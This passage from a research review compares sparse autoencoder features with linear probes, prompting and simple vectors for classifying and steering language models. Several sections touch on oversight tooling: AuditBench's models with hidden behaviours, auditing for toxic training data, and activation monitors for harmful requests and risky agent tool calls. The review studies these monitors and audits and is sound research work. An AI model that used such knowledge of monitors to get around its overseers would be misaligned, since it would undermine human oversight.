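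The tester can also test both versions of the agent on the same models and subtract the scores model by model, so that differences in difficulty between models largely cancel out. When the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this pairing halves the variance of the difference, and the test needs half as many models.

### What a failure can mean

The refund sorter depends on four steps. The SAE's dictionary must contain a suitable feature, the label must describe it correctly, some rule must pick that feature out from tens of thousands of others, and the sorter's builder must use it well. If each step worked 80% of the time, independently of the rest, all four would work together only 41% of the time. A poor final score doesn't show which step failed, so the tester has to check them separately.

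| Step | Possible failure | Separate check |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | No feature corresponds to refund requests | Use labelled emails to find the best feature, ignoring the labels on the features |
| Label | The right feature has a misleading description | Replace the automatic label with one that a person has checked |
| Choice of feature | The search picks the wrong feature | Compare it with the best feature in the dictionary |
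| User | The user has the right information but misuses it | Compare the user with an ideal reasoner who has the same information |

Guo and colleagues ran the last of these checks in a small audit. They trained two models, one on data with toxic comments and one on data without, and had the language model Qwen3-14B act as the auditor. Qwen saw between one and five of the most important SAE features and judged which data a model had been trained on. An ideal reasoner could get close to the best possible score with just three features, but Qwen's accuracy improved by only 2 points with three and 4 points with five. The uplift was small because Qwen failed to use most of the information the SAE provided, so judging by uplift alone would make the SAE look almost useless.

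*AuditBench* (2026), a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, calls one version of this problem the "tool-to-agent gap". Some tools that did well in standalone tests did not improve the results of an investigator agent that used them.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracy score doesn't separate the quality of a tool from the agent's skill in using it. They tried five rules for choosing which SAE features to show the agent. On models not trained to explain themselves, average accuracy stayed between 72% and 75% under all five. This makes it less likely that a poor choice of rule explains the SAE's result, but the dictionary, the labels or the agent could still explain it.

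Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, points out that an unimpressive result may also mean that the task was too easy or too hard, or that users had a different scoring rule in mind. For example, an auditor who thinks false alarms are very harmful will stay silent in doubtful cases, and will do badly if the researchers score only accuracy.

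### Testing one finding or the tool that made it

Most published tests, including *Pando* and *AuditBench*, evaluate tools rather than individual findings. They apply a tool to many models and report the average uplift. This is efficient because one large experiment covers everything the tool produces under similar conditions. But an average uplift of 6 points could come from a tool that helps a little every time, or from one that is usually useless and occasionally decisive. Someone who accepts a finding because its tool passed is relying on the tool's track record, without direct evidence about that finding.

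A researcher can test a single finding by checking a prediction that follows from it, as with the refusal direction. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The label "customers asking for their money back" is falsifiable because it implies that the feature will separate refund requests from complaints about late delivery, and the shop can check whether it does.

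Testing every finding this way would take many runs. If each test needs about 1,000, then 1,000 findings need a million, even if they all share one baseline. Testing more findings also lets more useless ones pass by chance. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 findings are useful and each test has 80% power, so about 40 of the useful ones pass. With the usual 5% error rate, a useless finding has a 2.5% chance of appearing to help and a 2.5% chance of appearing to do harm. About 24 of the 950 useless findings will therefore also pass, making up more than a third of all accepted findings.

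Statisticians have standard corrections for this. Holm's method limits the chance of accepting even one useless finding, while the Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of useless findings among those accepted. Chandrahas (2026) used *evalci*, a software library that includes both, to apply Holm's method to a published ranking of nine language models on a test of 14,042 questions. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were no longer statistically significant. Both corrections require stronger evidence for each finding, so testing a large batch one by one takes even more than the million runs.

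## Do SAE features make better classifiers than a linear probe?

The evidence so far suggests that SAE features mostly do not make better classifiers than a linear probe. In the largest comparison, which covered 113 datasets, classifiers built on SAE features gave no consistent gain over ordinary ones, even in conditions where the researchers expected them to do better. A few studies have found an advantage, but it often shrank or disappeared against a stronger baseline.

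### Why a few features might beat thousands of numbers

An SAE probe is a classifier that takes the strengths of SAE features as its input instead of the raw activations. A dictionary can hold a million features, so the builder first has to choose some. The usual method is to calculate each feature's average strength on the positive training examples and on the negative ones, and take the difference:

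$$d_i = \left|\,\bar z_i^{\,+} - \bar z_i^{\,-}\,\right|$$

The builder keeps the *k* features with the largest differences and trains a classifier on those alone. For the refund sorter, suppose the feature "customers asking for their money back" has an average strength of 3.0 on refund requests and 0.2 on other emails. Its difference of 2.8 would probably rank it near the top.

A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 weights, one for each number in the activation, so it can fit many patterns in a few hundred emails. Smith and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pattern. Noise exists only in the training examples. A spurious correlation holds for all data of the original kind but fails elsewhere. For example, if most of the shop's refund requests arrived just after Christmas, mentions of presents would predict a refund request in January but not in July. True signal holds for both the original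 kind of data and other kinds. They hoped that a probe limited to a few meaningful features would have less room to fit noise and spurious correlations, and so would work better on unfamiliar data.

When training data is plentiful and similar to the test data, a linear probe on the activations should do at least as well as an SAE probe, because the SAE computes its features from those same activations and loses some information. SAE probes were most likely to do better when the training data was scarce or badly labelled, or when the test data differed from it.

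### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith and colleagues tested this by training probes to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They had 4,046 training examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. The out-of-distribution set came partly from other sources and included disguised harmful requests, and harmless ones that looked suspicious, in forms missing from the training data.

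They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The linear probe (often called a "dense" probe, because it uses every number in the activation) scored 1.0 on new examples of the familiar kind and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. The best single SAE feature did much worse and could not fit even the training data. A probe with about 20 features fitted the training data and did nearly perfectly on new examples of the familiar kind, but was clearly worse on the out-of-distribution set.

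The linear probe scored 0.999, which left almost no room for the SAE probe to do better. The team would still have been encouraged if the SAE probe had come close in a different way, but it fell short of that too.

The SAEs may have done worse than the linear probe because they had been trained on general text rather than on conversations with a chatbot. Smith and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the SAEs on chat data, but this closed only about half the gap. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data worked no better.

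They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction *ĥ* instead of the original activation *h*. This probe could use every number in *ĥ*, so any loss had to come from what the SAE had left out. The score fell by only 0.002 on familiar data, but by 0.048 on out-of-distribution data, or 0.039 with the fine-tuned SAE. After a drop of 0.048, the probe ranks about one pair of requests in 20 in the wrong order, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 for the original linear probe. The SAE had apparently discarded information that the probe needs mainly on out-of-distribution data.

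Smith and colleagues give several other possible explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many features to express it. Or it may be simple, but the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. It is also possible that the dictionary represents accidental cues just as well as meaningful ones. The selection rule ranks features by how well they separate the training examples, so a "Christmas presents" feature could make the list as easily as the refund feature. (The team had used SAE features to find and remove some accidental cues from the data beforehand, which probably helped the linear probe too.)

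The team called the results disheartening, but didn't think they alone justified a change of direction. Other groups had reported poor results for SAEs on probing, unlearning and steering at around the same time. Any one failure might be due to a badly chosen task, but the team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat the baselines. In March 2025, the team announced that it was giving SAE research a lower priority, and suggested that the field had over-invested in SAEs. It kept them as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour, and said it might return to the research if someone made progress on their main flaws.

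### What happened on 113 datasets?

Harmful intent is only one concept, and an unusually easy one for a linear probe. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses 113 yes-or-no classification tasks of widely varying difficulty, such as recognising whether a sentence contains a particular phrase and guessing whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. The main results are for Gemma 2 9B, with the core experiments repeated on Llama 3.1 8B. The study isn't fully independent of DeepMind's, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

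They first gave the probes up to 1,024 balanced, correctly labelled examples per task, and then made the conditions harder in four ways:

| Condition | What they changed |
|---|---|
| Scarce data | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples |
| Class imbalance | Between 5% and 95% of examples positive |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped |
| Distribution shift | Eight tasks with altered test data, such as translated sentences |

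With over a hundred tasks and many SAEs, some SAE probe will beat the baseline somewhere by luck. To avoid counting such wins, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated having to choose a method before seeing the test results. From five standard methods, including the linear probe, they picked the one with the best AUC on validation data, which is set aside for such choices, and recorded its score on the test data. Then they added SAE probes to the options and repeated the procedure. The change in the test score is the uplift from having SAE probes available. They called this the "quiver of arrows", with each method as an arrow.

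Adding SAE probes to the set of candidate classifiers can lower the test score. Suppose an SAE probe scores 0.91 on the validation data and 0.86 on the test data, while a linear probe scores 0.90 and 0.88. Someone who chooses by validation score will pick the SAE probe and score 0.02 lower on the test data than if they had only had the linear probe.

This is roughly what happened under normal conditions. The procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, it picked SAE probes for up to 40 tasks, but the average test score still didn't improve in any setting. So SAE probes often looked best on the validation data but didn't do better on the test data.

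The procedure needs validation data that resembles the test data, and such data is not available when labels are wrong or the test data has changed. Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with a linear probe in those conditions. The SAE probe had no overall advantage with noisy labels, and it often did worse on altered test data.

One SAE feature, labeled "mentions of living rooms", failed on altered data because it did not fire on the French translation of "living room". Used alone to detect the phrase, the feature scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 when the researchers translated them into French. The label would pass any test that used English text, but it suggests a more general concept than the feature represents.

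The researchers also tried using labels to improve the probes. They had OpenAI's o1 model rank the eight most predictive features for a task by how relevant their labels looked, and then dropped the least relevant. On the living-room task, this raised the AUC on French sentences by 0.024, which is small compared with the drop from 0.99 to 0.64. Choosing features by their labels would also have excluded a useful one, which identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989 but had the automatic label "names of researchers and scientific authors".

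### Early wins and stronger baselines

Kantamneni and Engels had reported much better results in an earlier blog post. Using more than 60 datasets, they found that SAE probes beat the baselines 27% of the time. This rose to 35% with fewer than 34 training examples, and with 30% of the labels wrong, SAE probes won on more than 40% of the datasets. They concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit, but have since withdrawn that conclusion in a note at the top of the post.

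Subhash and Josh explain in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that some of the SAE probes' earlier wins on noisy data came from comparing methods by their test scores. When they chose a method by validation scores instead, they couldn't reliably tell when the SAE probe would be better. The SAE probes' apparent advantage in finding flaws in datasets also faded once the researchers tried the same thing with an ordinary probe.

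Another early success came from using the whole text. The probes in the main experiments used only the last token's activation, which may not contain everything relevant from a long passage. Researchers at Anthropic had instead max-pooled the features, taking each one's highest strength anywhere in the text, and found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one biology dataset. Their baseline max-pooled the raw activations, which works poorly because a high value for one number in an activation doesn't usually mean anything in particular.

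Kantamneni and colleagues built a better baseline, which learns which tokens matter for the task. For a text with activations *x₁*, *x₂* and so on, it calculates:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\,x_t\cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{\,x_s\cdot q}}$$

Here *v* is an ordinary probe direction, and *q* is a second direction that determines each token's weight *aₜ*. The weights add up to 1. In a long email with one sentence about a refund, training can adjust *q* so that the tokens in that sentence get most of the weight.

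When SAE probes used only the last token, they beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Max-pooling raised this to 19.6% on a sample of 60 datasets, while the baselines still used only the last token. Adding the attention-pooled probe to the baselines lowered the figure to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent wins therefore depended on giving the SAE probe more of the text than the baselines.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats this as direct evidence that the choice of baseline matters. But it warns against attributing every disagreement between studies to that choice, because the studies also use different features, classifiers and parts of the model.

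A simpler method can also match an SAE. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested probes at OpenAI on a version of GPT-4o, using them to detect harassment, violence, incorrect factual answers and the sentiment of film reviews. On most of these tasks, max-pooled SAE probes beat a plain probe on the last token, which is more favourable to SAEs than Kantamneni's results. They also tried adding a question after the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and training a linear probe on the model's activation at the end of the question. This "prompted probe" was generally the best method with few training examples, and about as good as the SAE probe with many.

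The prompted probe was also more robust. In four tests on data that differed from the training set in language or format, it always did at least as well as the plain probe, while the SAE probe did worse than the plain probe in two. However, the prompted probe requires the model to process the text again with the question added. Tillman and Mossing recommend SAE probes when this extra computation is impractical, provided that training the SAE is feasible. Their SAE had 512,000 features and needed activations from 136 billion tokens before any fine-tuning.

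### Would a perfect SAE have won?

A commenter on Subhash and Josh's post argued that even a perfect SAE might fail their test. The researchers used the same layer of the model for every task, and the model may not represent every concept as a direction there. Other concepts may be combinations of many features, more than the SAE probe was allowed to use. A linear probe can still do reasonably well in both cases by adding up many weak clues. If so, the test provides little evidence about whether SAEs help people discover how a model works. Someone replied that this was fair for people who want SAEs only for discovery, but that SAEs are much less useful in practice if they capture the model's own concepts and these aren't the ones people need.

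Artificial data can separate the two explanations, because the researcher decides which concepts exist. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses activations built from known directions and tests how well classifiers detect when each direction is present. A perfect SAE would therefore have a single feature for each concept in the test. Classifiers are scored by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases detected). Linear probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common directions, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. At least in this setting, the SAEs did worse because they had not learned the concepts well enough. On real models, the reader's explanations may also contribute to the gap.

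Progress toward closing the gap with linear probes through better SAEs has been slow. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that newer ones performed slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that clearly beats other SAEs on the classification tasks in SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, but improves only marginally on them on Kantamneni's 113 datasets. Training itself may also add little, since the restricted SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested performed nearly as well as fully trained ones.

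*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts when a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. For example, a probe whose training data pairs concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, might fail when concept 1 appears with concept 3. The paper proposes computing a sparse code separately for each activation instead of using an SAE's trained encoder. A linear probe's win over today's SAEs therefore doesn't show that sparse codes are useless for classification.

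### An SAE probe in commercial use

The clearest success for SAE probes comes from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. Its *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a system for finding names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained its probes on invented messages and tested them on real ones. SAE probes should handle this kind of shift in data well, and they found more of the personal information in real messages than probes on raw activations did, including attention probes that Goodfire had tuned extensively.

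Goodfire was surprised by the result and offers several possible reasons. The gap between invented and real messages may be larger than the shifts in earlier studies. The task was to classify each token instead of a whole text. Many messages were in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B, the model being probed, handles less well than English. On English-only data, the SAE probe did not beat the probe on raw activations. The SAE was also relatively small, with eight features per activation dimension, compared with 32 in most earlier work. A larger dictionary may split one concept into many narrow features, which are harder to use with little training data.

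As a baseline that did not use Llama's activations, Goodfire also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a considerably smaller language model, on the same invented messages. DeBERTa matched the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of each item, and beat it when finding at least half of an item was enough. So the SAE probe gave an uplift over other probes, but not over the best method tested. Rakuten still chose the SAE probe. Goodfire argues that a company can cheaply add new probes to a model that is already running, whereas a fine-tuned model needs more training for each new category.

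### Paying for readability with accuracy

Some researchers now accept that a linear probe is at least as accurate, and use SAE features because people can read them. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) predicts when GPT-2 small will get the Mary-and-John task wrong. A classifier using the 100 most predictive SAE features had an AUC of 0.927, compared with 0.929 for one using the raw activations. The paper calls the SAE a useful "lens" because it lets the researcher name the features involved, but doesn't claim that it improves prediction.

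The loss in accuracy from using SAE features can be larger. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, built a monitor at the bank Barclays for AI agents that use external tools, such as a search engine or a program that sends email. Before each step, one probe predicts from the model's activations whether the agent needs a tool, and another predicts whether the next tool call carries low, medium or high risk. They trained the probes on records of agents at work, then tested them on held-out records and, without retraining, on a different benchmark. The table shows how often the probes were right.

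| Test | Gemma 3 27B, raw | Gemma 3 27B, SAE | GPT-OSS 20B, raw | GPT-OSS 20B, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool needed, held-out records | 81.0% | 71.4% | 81.8% | 75.3% |
| Risk level, held-out records | 96.3% | 88.5% | 94.0% | 90.3% |
| Tool needed, new benchmark | 81.9% | 77.7% | 84.7% | 87.6% |
| Risk level, new benchmark | 52.9% | 43.7% | 52.2% | 46.6% |

The raw-activation probes outperformed the SAE probes on every measure for both models on the held-out records, and in three of four comparisons on the new benchmark. The SAE probes' risk scores are also less impressive than they look, because most tool calls were low-risk. Always answering "low" would have been correct on about 89% of the GPT-OSS steps, compared with 90.3% for the SAE probe.

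Tatsat and Shater keep the SAE version anyway, because a bank has to audit its systems and investigate their failures. A raw probe gives only a score, while an SAE probe also shows which features contributed to it. Some of these features make sense, such as the top ones for risk in Gemma, which had labels like "usernames, passwords, authentication". But the top features for whether a tool was needed had labels like "legal and formal language" and "punctuation, numbers, list sequences", which would not tell an auditor much. In Gemma, the decision was also spread over many features. In a test on ten steps, removing the 200 most important features changed only one decision. Tatsat and Shater didn't measure whether auditors find more errors with the features than without them, which would be the downstream test of readability.

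In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) examined both accuracy and readability on clinical trials. The task was to use a trial's registered plan to predict how it would turn out, for example whether the researchers would complete it or stop early. Shen had a language model label 11,082 features of an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and kept the 1,772 whose labels did well in a detection test.

Shen built two SAE probes, one using the strength of each feature and the other using only whether each feature was present. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases, so guessing scores 50.

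| Prediction | Linear probe | SAE probe, strengths | SAE probe, present or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed or stopped early | 70.4 | 69.3 | 64.8 |
| Longer than the median trial | 74.4 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Any serious adverse event | 81.0 | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| More participants than the median | 72.1 | 74.1 | 64.0 |

The first SAE probe was statistically tied with the linear probe on all four tasks, but it was hardly more readable, because its five largest contributions made up only 2–3% of a prediction. A person can follow the second version. On trial completion, its top five features carried an average of 38% of the total weight of the features present. This version was as accurate as the linear probe at predicting a trial's length and 5 to 8 points worse on the other tasks.

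Shen also tested whether the features match concepts that doctors use. Experts had marked 167 attributes of the entry requirements in 1,000 trials, such as pregnancy or an allergy. For each attribute, Shen picked the feature that detected it best in half of the trials and tested that feature on the other half. SAE features detected 58 of the attributes with an F1 above 0.5, compared with 19 for a random dictionary of the same size and 5 for the model's neurons. This is much better evidence that the SAE learned something in training than Korznikov's tests, in which random SAEs nearly matched trained ones. Still, no single feature reached that fairly low threshold for about two thirds of the attributes, and a match with expert concepts doesn't make the predictions any more accurate.

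The readable features did have one measurable benefit. Shen gave the language model deepseek-v4-flash a list of the concepts found in each plan, with how strongly each had been associated with the outcome in past trials. Its balanced accuracy at predicting completion rose from 61.0 to 71.2, and it improved by a similar amount on the other tasks. When Shen reversed the direction of the associations, accuracy on completion fell well below 61.0, so the model was using the content of the list. But the plain linear probe had already scored 70.4 on completion, and on adverse events and the number of participants it scored about 4 points more than the language model did with the list. (These comparisons are rough, because Shen tested the language model on only 250 of the roughly 1,000 plans in each test set.)

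## Do SAE features steer a model better than prompts and simple vectors?

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AxBench* that SAE features steered models worse than prompts, fine-tuning and even the difference between two average activations. Later studies got better results by choosing features more carefully, but prompting still works much better. SAE features do seem more naturally suited to steering than to classification, because each comes with a direction to add to the activations and a label that suggests what adding it will do, so nobody has to collect examples first.

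### From a label to a steered answer

Suppose the shop wants its chatbot to bring up refunds. Someone searches the automatic labels, finds "customers asking for their money back", and adds that feature's direction *w* to the model's activation *h* at every token, with a strength α:

$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

If *h* is (1.2, 1.7, 0.1), *w* is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and α is 5, the new activation is (4.2, 5.7, 0.1). The rest of the model then runs on this new activation. A variant called clamping sets the feature to a fixed strength, whatever its strength was before.

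If α is too small, the output doesn't visibly change, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) shows that even a reasonable strength can have odd results. With a China feature turned up, Gemma 2 9B answered a question about what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. With an alcohol feature turned up, it correctly gave "bonsoir" as the French for "good evening", then advised the user to drink responsibly.

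AxBench introduced the scoring that Wang and colleagues later used to compare SAEs, the harmonic mean of a judge's 0-to-2 ratings for concept (*c*), instruction (*i*) and fluency (*f*):

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

The alcohol answer got 2, 2 and 1, for an overall score of 1.5. The Beijing answer got 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0.

### What did AxBench find?

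Wu and colleagues tested the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. Each concept was the automatically generated label of an SAE feature, taken from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists such features. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that included it, and 72 of Gemma's ordinary answers to other instructions served as negative examples. Most of the rival methods learned from these examples, while the SAE method used the feature with the matching label.

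The simplest rival is difference in means. It takes the average activation on the positive examples, *H*⁺, and subtracts the average on the negative ones, *H*⁻:

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

If activations average (2, 1, 3) on texts about refunds and (2, 0, 1) on other texts, the difference is (0, 1, 2). The first entry cancels because it is 2 in both averages. Wu and colleagues scaled the difference to length one and added it to the activations in the same way as an SAE feature.

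They also tested their own new method, ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction for both detecting and producing a concept. LoRA and LoReFT fine-tune a model by training a small number of extra parameters. For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini wrote an instruction for Gemma to include the concept in its answers.

Each method had ten user requests per concept. Where a method had an adjustable strength, the researchers tried 14 values on five of the requests and scored the best one on the other five. A separate test measured how well each method detected the concept in a passage, including some passages that used a related word in a different sense. These are the averages over the four layers:

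| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as the SAE on steering. The gap was wider on the larger model, where prompting scored about 1.07 and the SAE scored below 0.2. Difference in means beat the SAE by a much smaller margin, winning on about 59% of concepts with ties counted as half, and scored far below prompting. On detection, the SAE scored lower than even a classifier that counted the words in the passage, which reached 0.914 without using the model's activations.

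Clamping didn't help. It lowered the SAE's average steering score from 0.165 to 0.088.

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAE's low score to the labels, most of which GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini had written. These labels tended to describe particular words and miss broader ideas. A bad label lowers the SAE's score much more than the other methods' scores. If a feature is labeled "refunds" but makes the model talk about discounts, the SAE scores poorly, while the other methods still learn about refunds from their examples. So AxBench is a reasonable test of a complete finding (a feature together with its label), but a harsh test of the SAE's dictionary alone.

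Wu and colleagues tried to correct for this in the second SAE row of the table. For each concept, they ignored the labels and picked the feature that best separated the positive examples from the negative ones. Detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse. Similarly, the linear probe had nearly the best detection score but a steering score of only 0.098. A direction that is good for recognising a concept may be almost useless for producing it, which may also be why Wang and colleagues found a weak correlation between label scores and steering.

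### Choosing features by their effect on the output

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that AxBench used the wrong features. It distinguishes input features, which track what is in the text, from output features, which change what the model writes next.

One input feature fires on the word "primary". Steering Gemma 2 with it at moderate strength had no visible effect, and at high strength the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". By contrast, an output feature for hair, at the right strength, made the model continue "She saw a" by describing a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess.

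Their test for output features starts by working out which words a feature should promote. They multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each word, and keep the top 20 words. Then they give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", turn the feature up, and look at whichever of the 20 words now ranks highest. If that word has rank *r* in a vocabulary of |*V*| words, and probability *p*, the output score is:

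$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 words. Before steering, the highest-ranked of the feature's words is "refund", at rank 400 with a probability of 0.0001, so *P* is almost zero. After steering, "refund" ranks first with a probability of 0.6, so *P* and the output score are both about 0.6. The test needs no examples of the concept and takes about six seconds per feature on one graphics card.

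Arad and colleagues calculated these scores for 100 random features in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Output scores were close to zero in the first half of each model, and high scores appeared mainly in the last third. Few features were good at both tracking a word and promoting it. Even a low threshold of 0.01 eliminated about 60% of the features, and the rest produced noticeably more of the intended words.

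They then repeated AxBench's steering test on the 9B model, using only features with an output score of at least 0.1. The table compares their results with the original ones:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, repeated with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference in means, original | 0.322 | 0.158 |
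| ReFT-r1, original | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, original | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, original | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. The improvement is about threefold over the original SAE scores, but a good part of it appeared before they filtered anything. At layer 31, repeating the test raised the score from 0.140 to 0.387, and the filter added only another 21%. At layer 20, the filter raised the score by 86%.

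The repeat used different instructions and a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Arad and colleagues suggest that either the instructions or the instability of judge models could explain the higher scores. The other methods' scores in the table come from the original test, and they might also have been higher in the repeat.

The filtered SAE score also leaves out every concept whose feature failed the filter, while the other methods were scored on all 500 concepts at each layer. That is fine for someone who wants a few features that work. But if the shop's refund feature fails, a high average over the remaining features doesn't help the shop. A fairer comparison would score every method on only the concepts whose features passed the filter.

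### One meaning going in, another coming out

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent that writes one description of what activates a feature and another of what the feature promotes. To check the first description, a language model writes some prompts that should activate the feature and some similar ones that shouldn't. To check the second, the agent turns the feature up and sees which words become more or less likely. It can revise either description for up to ten rounds.

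They ran the agent on 250 SAE features from five layers of Gemma 2 2B, and both descriptions passed for 215 of them. For 70.7% of those 215 features, the two descriptions had different meanings:

| Relation | Share | Activated by | Promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
| Different but related | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
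| No clear connection | 7.0% | "progress" and related words | "whilst", "enquiry" |

Most automatic labels describe only what makes a feature fire. One feature in the first layer had the Neuronpedia label "Isolation and individualism". It fires on the word "alone", but turning it up promotes words such as "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel". Someone who relied on the label to steer the model would get a very different result from the one they wanted, even though the label is reasonably accurate about when the feature fires.

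Some mismatches would not ruin an attempt at steering. Liu and colleagues count a feature that fires on legal citations and promotes words like "statutes" and "enacted" as having two different meanings, but a judge looking for legal citations might well accept the steered text. The team sorted the pairs with help from a language model and reviewed them by hand, and the line between "same" and "related" is a matter of judgement. The share of labels that would seriously mislead someone is probably well below 70.7%.

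They then tested whether knowing both what activates a feature and how it affects the output helps to choose features for steering. Using 500 of AxBench's concepts at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, they had a language model judge from the agent's descriptions which features would steer well. Averaged over different numbers of features kept, this filter did 30.5% better than Arad's output score and 23.2% better than no filter.

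Those two figures together imply that filtering by output score did about 6% worse than not filtering. The method had worked well on the 9B model, which suggests that its benefit depends on the model or the test set-up. Even the better filter's gain is small in absolute terms. It raises the SAE's score by 23.2%, from 0.140 without a filter to about 0.17. In the original AxBench test at the same layer, difference in means scored 0.178 and prompting 0.731.

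### Better features or more supervision?

Jørgensen and Hansen got the best SAE results so far by replacing the automatic labels with topic tags chosen by people. The tags came from posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, where people ask questions about subjects such as cooking, law and sports. If a feature fires often in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely in others, its label becomes "baseball".

They used SAEs with about 131,000 features for two layers of Gemma 2 9B. For each forum, they discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best-matching pairs of features and tags. They tuned their settings on one layer and used the other only for the final test.

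On several forums, the features they selected steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting was still better overall, but the SAE features scored almost as high on the concept rating, which measures only whether the answer includes the labelled topic. So the new labels were mostly right about how the features affect the output, even though they were based on the texts that activate the features. Dropping the output score from the selection made little difference.

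This is evidence in favour of the dictionary, which contains directions that match recognisable topics and push the model towards them. If the dictionary alone had caused AxBench's poor scores, relabelling would not have fixed them. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels, so some of the gain came from picking good features and some from describing them better.

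This doesn't show that SAEs match fine-tuning, though, because the LoRA score comes from the original AxBench concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen didn't rerun LoRA on their own concepts. Forum tags like "baseball" are simpler than many automatic labels, and prompting also scored higher on the tags than on AxBench's concepts, so LoRA might have improved too.

Jørgensen and Hansen's selection also favours SAE features, because they considered every possible match between a feature and a tag and kept only the best. AxBench instead started from a concept and tested how well each method could produce it. This difference probably explains much of the contrast with AxBench's own attempt to choose features using labelled examples, which had to find a feature for every concept and didn't improve steering at all.

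The supervision also removes the SAE's main advantage. Anyone with a few hundred posts about baseball and a few hundred about other things can make a steering vector within minutes by subtracting the two average activations, without training an SAE. These results most need that baseline, but Jørgensen and Hansen compare their features with the difference-in-means score from AxBench and don't compute new vectors from the forum posts. Until someone does, nobody can tell how much of the result comes from the SAE and how much from the tags.

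Another reason for caution is that the same method did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well. The judge also scores some answers too low. When a Spain feature made Gemma write code comments in Spanish, the judge gave the answer 0 on whether it included the concept. A small trial with Danish students suggested that people would rate some answers more generously than the judge, but found no clear bias towards any one method.

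*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several steering methods and tasks, the features that score highest on matching labelled data are not the best set for steering. When an SAE has split a concept into several features, those that point in a similar direction to a linear probe for the behaviour tend to steer about equally well, so adding them to the selection could help. But finding them requires a probe, which also requires labelled examples.

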